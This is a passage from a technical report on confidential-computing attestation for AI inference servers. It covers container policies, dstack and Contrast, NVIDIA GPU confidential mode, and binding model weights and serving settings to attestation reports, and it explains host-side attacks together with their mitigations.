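| Intel SGX | CONFIGID | 64 bytes | The hash and 16 zero bytes |
| Arm CCA | Realm Personalization Value | 64 bytes | The hash and 16 zero bytes |

The hardware doesn't interpret these fields. On SEV-SNP, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains, the secure processor copies whatever the hypervisor supplied at the end of the launch into the report. The host can therefore write any value it likes. Suppose A is the owner's policy and B is one that permits everything:

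| Policy the host delivers | Hash in the field | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | H(A) | The guest enforces A, and the verifier accepts it |
| B | H(A) | The guest refuses B |
| B | H(B) | The guest enforces B, and the report contains the wrong hash |
| B, to a guest modified to skip the comparison | H(A) | The guest enforces B, and the launch measurement is wrong |

In the last two rows, only the verifier can stop the host. If the verifier doesn't compare the field with H(A), the host can deliver B with its matching hash, and every check inside the guest succeeds. Even a match proves nothing unless the verifier also checks the launch measurement, because the host may have written H(A) into the report of a guest that ignores policies.

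### What a policy has to restrict

Parma's policy controls 17 kinds of action. The agent mounts an image layer only if the layer's dm-verity root hash is in the policy, and it combines layers only in a listed order. Before creating a container, it checks the command, environment variables, working directory and mounts. It also checks the policy before starting an extra process, sending a signal, writing logs or letting the host inspect a program's stack. The agent can keep track of earlier actions, so it can refuse to mount a second device over one it has already checked.

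Johnson and colleagues argue by induction that the protection lasts as long as the guest runs. The guest starts in a state that the verifier has checked, and each permitted action leads from one safe state to another, so any sequence of permitted actions ends in a safe state. Whether every permitted action is safe depends on the policy's author, since a single rule that is too loose lets the host reach an unsafe state. The argument also covers only what the host does through the agent, so it doesn't rule out an attack that exploits a bug in the serving engine.

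The following rule, written in the policy language Rego, comes from a sample policy in Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* documentation, with the example server's engine in place of the original web server.

```
default CreateContainerRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
    some storage in input.storages
    storage.source == "registry.example/engine@sha256:4f1c..."
}
```

The rule names the image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents, so the host can't substitute another image. But the rule sets no other conditions. A hostile host could send this request:

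| Part of the request | What the owner wants | What the host sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | engine@sha256:4f1c... | engine@sha256:4f1c... |
| Command | python3 -m engine | python3 -m engine |
| Environment | PORT=8000 | PORT=8000, PYTHONPATH=/extra |
| Additional mounts | None | A disk from the host, at /extra |

The agent accepts the request because one of the storage entries has the right source. PYTHONPATH makes Python search /extra before its own standard library. If the host's disk contains a file named json.py, the engine runs that file instead of Python's standard json module, and the code in it can copy every prompt. The image, the launch measurement and the policy's hash still match their expected values.

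The host may need only one of the two changes. It could mount its disk over the engine's directory, which would hide the original files. If the engine reads its log server's address from an environment variable, the host could change that variable and receive the logs. Auditors of WhatsApp's confidential AI service also found a gap involving environment variables.

A safe rule has to restrict the command, the environment variables and the mounts as well as the image. The generated policies in *Deep Dive*, Microsoft's account of confidential containers on its Kubernetes service, list the permitted values for each container. The agent rejects a command line that differs from the listed one. Environment variables are harder to list exactly, because Kubernetes adds some that contain the network addresses of other services. A 2025 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM included these variables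 among the acceptable variations. An application that uses such an address should authenticate the service it reaches, since the host may have chosen the address.

Most owners generate their policies with a tool. Confidential Containers recommends genpolicy, which reads the Kubernetes deployment files, but warns owners to review its output before using it in production. Some installations start with a permissive default policy. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells customers not to use that default in production, and at least to disable ExecProcessRequest, the instruction that lets a cluster administrator run commands inside a container.

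### The cost of enforcement

Johnson and colleagues measured how much Parma slows down containers on a server with a 32-core AMD processor. They ran each program without memory protection, then under SEV-SNP, and then under SEV-SNP with a policy.

| Test | Unprotected | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| redis, a database (thousand requests per second) | 68 | 56 | 55 |
| SPEC2017 integer benchmarks (score) | 8.43 | 7.33 | 7.30 |

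They also tested Nvidia's Triton inference server with one to four clients sending continuous requests. SEV-SNP reduced its throughput by 26%, and the policy lowered it by about another 1%. For the nginx web server, the policy increased latency by less than 1%.

These small differences are expected because the agent consults the policy when the host makes a request to it, not when a running program handles a request. The tests didn't measure how long containers take to start, although most of the checks happen then. They measured only speed, so the case that enforcement is secure still depends on the induction argument. The listed hardware includes no GPU, so the 26% figure is a poor guide to how much a large language model served from a GPU would slow down.

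### Initialisation data in Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers hashes the policy as part of its initialisation data, or initdata, a text document that also holds settings for the guest's own services, such as the address of the server that releases keys. *Policing a Sandbox* explains that initdata isn't secret but that changes to it could expose the workload's data. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) lists initdata among the things a confidential pod typically requires.

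The host puts the document's hash in HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID, and a program in the guest called the Attestation Agent stops the pod from starting if the document doesn't match. On platforms that rely on a virtual TPM, the Attestation Agent instead extends the hash into PCR 8 after launch, which records a mismatch but doesn't stop the pod.

The hash covers the exact text of the document, so the same settings written in two formats, such as JSON and TOML, produce different hashes. The document also names the hash algorithm, and Red Hat notes that anyone calculating the reference value has to use that algorithm.

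### Contrast's Coordinator

Contrast, Edgeless Systems' product for Kubernetes, uses the same kind of document and the same agent, which comes from the Kata Containers project. According to Edgeless Systems, an earlier version hashed only the policy. The documentation for version 1.26, *Policies*, describes a SHA-256 hash of the whole initdata document, so the hash now also covers the other settings.

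Contrast adds a central verifier, the Coordinator, which runs in a confidential VM. The owner gives it a manifest that lists the permitted initdata hashes. Each new pod sends the Coordinator an attestation report. The pod's initdata hash must be on the list for it to receive a certificate for communicating with the other pods. A user can then verify the Coordinator and its manifest without checking every pod.

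Edgeless Systems lists several things that Contrast's policies don't check:

- The host can start a pod's containers in any order or leave some out. If one container filters the traffic of another, the host can omit the filter.
- The host can leave out an environment variable. If a server requires a password only when REQUIRE_LOGIN is set, the host can remove the requirement by dropping the variable. The program should refuse to start when a security setting is missing.
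- Volumes other than a container's root filesystem have no integrity checks. The host can therefore alter configuration files that Kubernetes mounts into the container.

### dstack's hash of the deployment file

In dstack, the guest reads the list of containers from app-compose.json when it boots, instead of the host starting them one at a time. This file contains an ordinary Docker Compose file, which lists the containers and their settings. It also contains the names of permitted environment variables and an optional script that runs before the containers. zkSecurity (2025), which audited dstack for its developer, Phala, reports that the guest hashes app-compose.json and extends the hash into RTMR 3 before requesting any keys.

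RTMR 3 as a whole has no fixed reference value. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) lists ten events that the guest records there at startup. One is the measurement of whichever key server answered, which can differ between boots. The verifier therefore has to replay the log and then pick out the hash of app-compose.json. dstack hashes each event's name together with its content, so an attacker can't relabel an entry without making the replayed value differ from RTMR 3.

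Since version 0.5.2, dstack has also used MRCONFIGID, in one of two formats:

```
no key server:    01 ‖ hash of app-compose.json ‖ 15 zero bytes
with key server:  02 ‖ H( hash of app-compose.json ‖ application ID ‖
                          type of key provider ‖ its identity ) ‖ 15 zero bytes
```

The second format prevents the host from quietly connecting the guest to the host's own key server. A verifier needs to know which function H is to calculate this value. Phala's description specifies Keccak-256, but the sample code uses SHA3-256, which pads its input differently and gives a different result.

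Phala presents MRCONFIGID as the simpler check, but its complete code example verifies only the report's signature and this field, which isn't enough. The host could boot a malicious operating system and write the expected value into MRCONFIGID, as in the last row of the table of policies A and B. The verifier must also check MRTD and the first three runtime registers, which identify the software that reads app-compose.json. If MRCONFIGID is zero, the guest skips its own comparison, so the verifier must check RTMR 3 instead.

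| System | Where the hash goes | What the hash covers | How the system identifies images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parma (2023 design) | HOST_DATA | Policy | dm-verity root hash of each layer |
| Confidential Containers | HOST_DATA, MRCONFIGID or PCR 8 | Policy and guest settings | Digests in the policy, if the owner includes them |
| Contrast 1.26 | HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID | Policy and guest settings | Digests that the tool adds to the policy |
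| dstack | RTMR 3 and MRCONFIGID | app-compose.json | Whatever the Compose file contains |

dstack's hash leaves out some of the files that the host passes to the guest. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found that the host could change two of them, .sys-config.json and .user-config, without affecting RTMR 3. Phala responded with documentation on why it considered measuring them unnecessary. But containers can read .user-config, so an application that takes security settings from that file has to authenticate them itself.

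The auditors found a second agent in the production image, QEMU's guest agent, which lets a host run commands and read files in the guest. To use it, the host would first have had to attach a particular device. Attaching it at launch would have changed the runtime measurements, and dstack's configuration didn't allow attaching it later. Phala removed the agent anyway.

### Mutable image tags

People often refer to an image by a tag, such as engine:latest. Whoever controls the image's entry in the registry can move the tag to another image. If app-compose.json uses a tag, an attacker with that access can replace the serving engine without changing the file's hash. The guest downloads the new image at its next start and still passes attestation. zkSecurity rated this problem medium severity and recommended that dstack reject any image without a digest.

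Phala agreed to make digests a documented requirement for production, but deployers still have to add them. In May 2026, the example in dstack's README still identified the image for the vLLM serving engine by a tag, vllm/vllm-openai:latest, instead of a digest. Phala's *Verify your application* says the Compose file's hash proves exactly which images are running, but this is true only if the file gives a digest for every image. Verifiers therefore have to read the file as well as compare its hash.

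Contrast avoids the problem by looking up each image's digest when it generates the policy. The guest then downloads an image only if the host requests that digest. Docker's *Trust model for Compose files* advises developers to treat a changed digest as a code change and review the new content first.

### Secrets supplied after launch

The host can read a policy or an initdata document, so neither should contain passwords or keys. These can easily end up there by accident. For example, Contrast's tool copies permitted environment variables into the policy, including values from Kubernetes secrets. Anyone allowed to view the pod's definition can then read those values.

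The guest should instead obtain secrets from a key server after attestation, much as a SNPGuard guest obtains its disk key from the owner. In Parma's example, the key server checks the policy hash as well as the launch measurement. The guest must also know that it has reached the right key server. The sample configuration from Confidential Containers gives an unencrypted web address for the server and no certificate, so a host that controls the network could answer at that address and supply secrets of its choosing. Including the key server's certificate in initdata prevents this, because the initdata hash covers the certificate.

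dstack's encrypted environment variables have a similar weakness. The developer encrypts the values with the application's public key and leaves the result with the host. The host can't decrypt them, but it can get the same public key from the key server, encrypt other values and replace the file. zkSecurity explains that app-compose.json limits the names of the variables, so the host can't introduce LD_PRELOAD, which would load a library into the program. It can still change the value of any permitted variable. If API_KEY is on the list, for example, the host could make the engine use an account that the host controls. Phala said it planned to add authentication. Until an application has such a check, its developer should sign sensitive values or have the application verify them.

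Secrets can also leak through logs. At the time of the audit, dstack gave the host everything that containers wrote to their standard output, which for an inference server might include prompts. Phala planned to turn this off by default in production images.

### Changing a policy

The host-data field is fixed at launch, so a new policy requires a new guest and a new expected hash. The verifier must also stop accepting the old hash, just as it must for an old disk image. With Contrast, the owner does this by removing the old hash from the Coordinator's manifest.

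dstack gives each application an ID, by default the first 20 bytes of the hash of its original app-compose.json. The ID stays the same after updates so that new versions can get the keys to existing data. It therefore doesn't identify the current software, and the key server has to decide which new hashes to approve.

zkSecurity found that the key server in dstack's test setup didn't make this decision. It released an application's original keys whatever the new hash was. A malicious host could add a script to app-compose.json, restart the guest and have the script send out the keys. The guest recorded the changed file correctly in RTMR 3, but the key server never looked at that value. Phala added a warning to its documentation. According to dstack's README, the production key server enforces rules that the developer sets in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and these rules can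 require several people to approve an update.

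## What a confidential GPU reports

A container policy can fix which serving engine runs in the guest, but the engine runs most of its computation on the GPU. Neither an SEV-SNP nor a TDX report covers what the GPU runs or stores. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In that mode, the GPU produces its own signed attestation report.

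### Firmware, configuration and versions

Much of NVIDIA's design is proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studied it by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100. The extracted report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to NVIDIA.

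The hashes cover three kinds of content:

- **Firmware.** This includes the VBIOS, which is stored on the card, and further firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU's microcontrollers at startup.
- **Fuses.** These are permanent settings in the chip.
- **Selected registers.** Their values show whether the GPU has configured itself for confidential mode. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical.

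NVIDIA's reference files use generic names for the records, such as Measurement_1. A verifier can see that record 9 doesn't match but can't tell from its name what it covers.

A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently disabling a channel with fuses. According to an NVIDIA advisory, this changes the measurements, and repaired GPUs can fail attestation under drivers older than 550.127.05. The right response is to update the driver rather than set the verifier to ignore the mismatch, which would also hide a real attack.

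NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results that its verification software returns for each GPU. More than half show whether signatures, certificates and reference files are valid. The others include the hardware model, an identifier for the GPU, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether the measurements and nonce matched, and whether debugging is on. None describes the contents of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the GPU kernels, the model's weights and intermediate results during inference.

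### Which replacements change the report

A developer loaded a modified driver into the guest's kernel, and the GPU still passed attestation. The reply on NVIDIA's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly, and that the driver file, one of the two reference files, covers the firmware the driver loads.

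In the example inference server, five replacements would have these effects:

| Part replaced | Does the GPU's report change? | What can detect the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VBIOS | Yes | The GPU's report |
| Firmware loaded by the driver | Yes | The GPU's report, and the guest's disk protection |
| Driver | No | The guest's disk protection, such as dm-verity |
| GPU kernels | No | The protection on the disk or container that holds them |
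| Weights | No | A hash that the guest checks when loading them |

### The indirect argument for the GPU's contents

A verifier can still draw conclusions about the GPU's memory if measured software in the guest controls everything that enters it. The argument has five steps:

1. The CPU's attestation report and the guest's disk protection identify the driver, the program that checks the GPU, and the serving engine.
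2. The host switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. As Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the reset wipes the GPU's memory and registers and sets up a firewall against the host.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. An H100 uses 44 of them for different kinds of traffic.
4. The guest requests the GPU's report, compares it with NVIDIA's reference values, and marks the GPU as ready for work.
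5. The engine sends weights and GPU kernels to the GPU in encrypted form, through memory that the host can see. The GPU decrypts them inside a protected region of its own memory.

If every step holds, the GPU contains only what the guest's measured software put there. The GPU's kernels and weights are then measured indirectly, provided the software also checks the files it loads. The GPU's report alone can't support this conclusion, because a guest running a hostile engine would get the same report.

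Gu and colleagues tested part of step 2 by reading the whole 16 MB window through which a host accesses an H100's registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned such values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, so the researchers couldn't determine whether exposing them is safe.

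The argument also depends on the guest staying secure. A host that takes over the guest's kernel with an attack like WeSee gains the driver's session keys and can load anything onto the GPU without changing the GPU's report.

### When the guest skips the check

The GPU doesn't verify its own report, so the guest has to perform step 4. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), in full confidential mode the driver doesn't accept work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set. NVIDIA's software normally sets this bit after a successful check, but a user can also set it by hand. If a startup script always sets the bit, the server will work even when the GPU is in an unacceptable state. The verifier therefore has to read the measured script, or request the GPU's report and check it independently.

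The host sets confidential mode to on, off or devtools. Devtools mode gives developers access to counters for measuring a program's performance. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) warns that an attacker could use these counters to infer what the GPU is doing. In this mode the ready bit is already set, so a guest that takes the bit as proof of a successful check could send prompts to a GPU that would have failed a real one. If the guest accepts a GPU with confidential mode off, the host can read the GPU's memory directly.

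### When the verifier accepts old firmware

The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. Comparing measurements doesn't rule out such a version, because the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's report and downloads the reference files for those versions. A match shows that the GPU is running a genuine copy of that release, but it doesn't show that the release is recent enough.

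The verifier needs its own minimum for both version numbers. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations and the status of their reference files. If NVIDIA suspends a certificate, its software returns a warning that the verifier should also read. Some versions have no reference file. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that confidential computing may not support these versions, and advises against using one if its lookups keep failing.

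Firmware updates can limit how far back a host can roll a GPU. For example, NVIDIA doesn't support returning to Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once a GPU has version 1.8.0. This limit doesn't apply to a GPU that never received the update, so the verifier still has to check the firmware version.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A single check is enough to stop a host from swapping the GPU later, because a reset destroys the session keys and a replacement GPU can't decrypt the guest's data. But if a server runs for months, someone may find a flaw in its firmware after that check, so the verifier should recheck the firmware versions against the minimum it currently accepts.

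### When nothing ties the GPU to the guest

Valid reports from a guest and a GPU don't show that the guest is using that GPU. In the attestation design Intel describes, separate services appraise the TDX evidence and the GPU evidence. Suppose an operator runs the approved guest with an unprotected GPU and keeps a genuine confidential GPU in another server. If a remote verifier collects the two reports separately, the operator can supply one from each machine. Using the same nonce for both reports doesn't prevent this, because the operator can pass it to both machines.

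The guest can close this gap by putting a hash of the GPU's report into the 64 free bytes of its own report, together with the nonce and its public key. The verifier then knows that the guest received this particular GPU report. The verifier still has to trust the guest's measured code to get the report from the GPU it will use.

The host can try the same trick on the guest by forwarding the guest's request to the distant GPU and returning a fresh, genuine report. To prevent this, the driver has to confirm that the GPU identified in the report also took part in the key exchange.

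A guest with several GPUs has to check each one. It should also confirm that their identifiers differ, since otherwise one genuine GPU could supply the reports for all the others.

### What leaks between guest and GPU

Step 5 assumes that encryption protects everything travelling between the guest and the GPU. Gu and colleagues examined six data paths on an H100 and found several gaps:

| Data path | What the researchers found |
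| --- | --- |
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents, but readable headers and queue positions. By changing the positions, the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted contents, but timing that can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory fault reports | Encrypted contents, but the host can see when a new fault occurs |
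| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Some unprotected queue data and completion signals. Signatures may still stop the host from running altered commands. |
| Commands to wipe memory | Signed but readable commands, with unprotected completion signals |
| Data from CUDA programs, including weights and GPU kernels | Unknown, because this part of NVIDIA's software is closed |

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, so the last path matters most for inference. The researchers could only infer how it must work if it meets the design's goals. The other paths had readable headers and signals with the drivers tested, versions 550 and 570. Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt all data entering and leaving them with 256-bit AES-GCM, which also detects changes, is therefore too broad, at least for those drivers. Gu and colleagues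 reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

None of these leaks exposed prompts or weights directly. They still weaken the claim that the host can't influence the GPU at all, and they wouldn't appear in either attestation report.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

In confidential mode, the firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's protected memory without measuring what that memory contains. It therefore protects a sabotaged copy of the weights just as it protects the approved ones.

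A firewall controls access to Hopper's HBM, but the memory isn't encrypted, so it holds the weights and prompts as plaintext. The HBM sits in the same package as the GPU, so there is no exposed memory bus to tap. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, including this one.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts HBM. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that both generations leave it in plaintext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but it measures speed and takes the security guarantees as given. Its list of the four boundaries that confidential mode encrypts or restricts doesn't include HBM.

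Whether a confidential GPU encrypts traffic with its memory seems to depend on the model, judging by NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025. NVIDIA states there that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has external memory chips, encrypts this traffic. The entry for the B200, which has HBM, is very similar but has no such statement. The omission suggests, but does not establish, that the B200 leaves this traffic unencrypted. The difference would make sense because an attacker can reach external memory chips more easily than HBM.

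A deployer should assume that a B200 holds weights and prompts in plaintext HBM. NVIDIA's 2025 white paper seems to suggest otherwise when it mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". But the same words appear in the 2023 paper about Hopper, whose HBM isn't encrypted, so they are no evidence of a change in Blackwell.

Jain and colleagues propose software that is meant to make a stolen copy of HBM harder to use, but not to guarantee secrecy. It shuffles a model's layers and scatters its weights across physical memory, while presenting the normal layout to the serving engine. They report nearly unchanged performance. The method doesn't stop an attacker who can read the memory mappings.

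### Traffic between GPUs

The example server's 140 GB of weights don't fit in an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. The server would have to split the model across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections.

On Hopper, NVIDIA supports this with Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in a server. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between the GPUs themselves. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on NVIDIA's forum confirms that a physical attacker could compromise the unencrypted data, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. No other customer has a GPU on these connections, so the remaining risk comes from someone with access to the machine.

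Blackwell has hardware for encrypting NVLink. NVIDIA's white paper described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but that month's driver release still allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption under the 590 driver. A verifier who requires encrypted NVLink therefore has to check the GPU generation, the driver and the mode.

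The slowdown from confidential mode depends on how much the GPUs communicate. Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. With well-configured software, serving a 229-billion-parameter model was about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower. A single B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, which is enough to hold the example server's weights without using NVLink.

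NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing over NVLink to 72 GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, each customer's VM runs inside a hardware-protected boundary.

### Measuring GPU memory at run time

Gu and colleagues mention three earlier research systems that examine or control what a GPU runs more directly:

- **Graviton** (2018) changes the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the CPU. Its designers couldn't modify an NVIDIA GPU and had to test the idea by emulation.
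- **SAGE** (2023) needs no new hardware. A program in an Intel SGX enclave acts as a local verifier and establishes a trusted starting point on a GPU that is already running.
- **Honeycomb** (2023) analyses a GPU program's code when it is loaded to check that the program is safe to run.

SAGE and Honeycomb come closest to attesting GPU kernels, but neither adds the kernels to the report that NVIDIA's hardware signs. Honeycomb examines code, so it wouldn't detect substituted weights.

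A guest could also copy the weights back from the GPU and hash them. Asad and Grunseid measured such transfers at about 10 GB per second, so copying 140 GB would take about 14 seconds before any hashing. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the hash should stay the same. But the guest would read the weights through its own driver, and a malicious driver could return the expected bytes. The check could catch a loading error, but it gives a verifier no evidence independent of the guest.

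The rest of the memory has no stable reference value. Intermediate results change with every request, and some serving software benchmarks several versions of a GPU kernel and keeps the fastest. Two uncompromised servers with the same image can therefore have different kernels in memory.

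## Model weights and serving configuration

An inference server reads its weights from disk after the guest has started, so neither the launch measurement nor the GPU's report identifies them. The operator of the example server could swap its 70-billion-parameter model for a cheaper one and still present two valid reports. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, also warns that a provider might quietly switch to a compressed copy of the model, or shorten its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) when traffic is heavy.

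### Binding the weights to the report

| Method | What a verifier learns | What the host can change after the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the weights in the guest's initial memory | The launch measurement itself identifies them | Nothing, unless it breaks the memory protection |
| Check a disk against a measured root hash | The guest can read only these weights | The disk, but the guest rejects altered blocks |
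| Hash the files once at loading | The loader saw these weights | The files, if the engine reads them from disk again |
| Check a signature or a transparency-log entry | Somebody approved or published these weights | The files, as with a single hash |
| Encrypt the weights and release the key after attestation | Only approved software received the key | The encrypted data, unless the guest also checks its integrity |

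Putting the weights in initial memory is rarely practical, because AMD's secure processor would have to hash 34 million pages before the guest could start. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with Nitro Enclaves, which can need several times the size of their image in memory. Schnabl and colleagues therefore sent the weights in after launch and had the enclave's code hash them.

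Checking each file's hash once, at loading, is simpler. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, store the expected hashes of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, in a measured container image. A loader compares the downloaded files with these hashes before the serving engine may open them. A host that controls the disk can still give the loader the right bytes and the engine different ones. To prevent this, the guest has to either keep the checked copy in private memory, which takes 140 GB for the example server, or hash the same bytes that it sends to the GPU.

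The guest can also reuse the hash in later evidence. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the guest hashes the weights once at startup and includes the result in a signed statement about each answer. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts a hash of the weights in the evidence that its system gives regulators about an AI agent's actions. A hash taken at startup covers what the loader read, so it wouldn't reveal a later change in the GPU's memory.

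A signature shows who approved the weights but, as Tinfoil points out, doesn't protect the disk after the check. As with signed disk images, the host can also supply an older signed version. Signing is also "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to modelvet, a small open-source scanner for downloaded models. A transparency-log entry makes a hash public, but somebody still has to check that the hash belongs to the promised model.

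### Modelwrap

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap binds weights with dm-verity. The deployer prepares a model as follows:

1. The deployer names a Hugging Face repository and an exact commit, which identifies one version of its files.
2. Modelwrap downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a fixed layout.
3. It packs them into a read-only filesystem and builds the hash tree.
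4. The deployer copies the root hash into a file called tinfoil-config.yml and publishes that file on GitHub.
5. A GitHub workflow calculates the expected launch measurement and records it in Sigstore's transparency log.

Tinfoil's blog post, last updated in June 2026, puts the root hash directly on the kernel command line. Tinfoil's current documentation describes an extra link, in which the command line contains a hash of tinfoil-config.yml:

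```
launch measurement
  -> kernel command line
    -> SHA-256 hash of tinfoil-config.yml
      -> root hash of the weights
        -> every block of the weights
```

At boot, the guest compares the configuration file with the hash on the command line. It then opens the weights with dm-verity, using the root hash from the file. The documentation calls this a separate check because the guest's kernel performs it, not the processor. The launch measurement covers the weights indirectly in both versions, but in the current version the root hash isn't on the command line. A verifier has to get the configuration file, confirm that its hash matches the measured one, and read the root hash from the file.

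For the example server's 140 GB, with 4,096-byte blocks and 128 hashes per block, the tree has four levels:

| Level | Number of blocks |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes, level 1 | 267,029 |
| Hashes, level 2 | 2,087 |
| Hashes, level 3 | 17 |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 |

The hashes fill 269,134 blocks, or 1.1 GB. That is 0.79% of the size of the weights, close to the figure of about 0.8% that Tinfoil measured on its own models.

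Tinfoil packed a 549 MB model in 5 seconds, a 183 GB model in 4 minutes 5 seconds, and a 554 GB model in 13 minutes 25 seconds. At the speed of the two larger builds, packing 140 GB would take a little over three minutes and would be done once per version.

dm-verity slows loading every time the server starts. Uncached reads from a fast disk took about 80% longer. The disk speeds that Sommer and colleagues measured in a confidential VM imply a bigger penalty, about 55 seconds instead of 21 to read 140 GB. Tinfoil plans to use Linux 6.19, which makes uncached reads through dm-verity roughly 35% faster. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed.

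A dm-verity disk normally starts with a header that describes its format. The attacks on LUKS2 showed that it is dangerous to trust a header the host can edit, and Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) explains how the guest avoids reading the dm-verity header. Instead, the hash algorithm and block sizes are constants in the code, the data size comes from the attested configuration, and the salt is a hash of the model's name and commit.

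Anyone can check a public model's root hash by running Modelwrap on the same Hugging Face commit and comparing the result. This works because, according to Tinfoil's *Model weights*, the hash depends only on the commit and a numbered packing format.

When someone uses Tinfoil's own API, their software verifies a router in its own confidential VM, and the router verifies the VM that runs the model. The router's measured code fixes which GitHub repository each model name refers to, but it accepts the latest release of that repository, so a release with different weights doesn't change the router's measurement. The release does leave a public record, and the router lists the releases it is using, so a user who wants particular weights also has to read that list.

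### What changes the answers while the weights stay fixed

| Setting | What it changes | How to bind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantisation at load time | The engine rounds the weights to fewer bits as it reads them | Measure the engine's start-up flags |
| Adapters | Small extra sets of weights alter the model's behaviour | Verify them like the weights, and disable loading while the server runs |
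| System prompt and chat template | The text placed around the user's message | Store both in measured configuration or on a verified disk |
| Context limit | How much of a long conversation the model can use | Measure the start-up flags |
| Other engine flags | Default sampling settings, for example | Measure the start-up flags |
| Compiled kernel caches | The code that runs on the GPU | Rebuild the cache in guest memory at each start |
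| Code in model files | Anything the engine's process is allowed to do | Use a format that holds only data, and disable custom code |

dm-verity can't detect quantisation at load time, because the engine reads the right bytes and rounds them afterwards. The effect can be noticeable. Schnabl and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It scored 51.4% with 4-bit weights in an enclave and 58.9% with 16-bit weights on a GPU. The context size also differed, and two more runs with 4-bit weights scored 48.6% and 52.6%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But every 4-bit run scored lower than the 16-bit one.

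Tinfoil's tinfoil-config.yml lists the engine's start-up command and its container's digest along with the root hash. Adding a quantisation flag there changes the launch measurement. Shiina and colleagues also bind the start-up command, through the initialisation data in Confidential Containers. Verifiers should expect some of these flags to change for harmless reasons. Phala found that a default scheduling option in the vLLM engine normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step but adds about 4 milliseconds in confidential mode, so an operator might well turn it off.

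Adapters often belong to someone other than the owner of the main model. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that even when a connection is bound to attested software, the application must still define which models it approves. *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the main weights and adapter together and includes the system prompt in the signed statement about each answer. The paper's claim that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them is too strong for short texts, because anyone can hash guesses and compare the results. A deployer with a secret system prompt should mix a random value into the hash.

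vLLM can save the GPU kernels it compiles, normally under the user's home directory, so that the next start is quicker. If that directory is on an unprotected disk, the host can plant its own code there. Tinfoil's sample configuration keeps the root user's home directory in memory, which rules this out. Tinfoil also offers encrypted persistent volumes, but these are outside the measurement and the host can restore an older copy. They are therefore a poor place for kernel caches or adapters.

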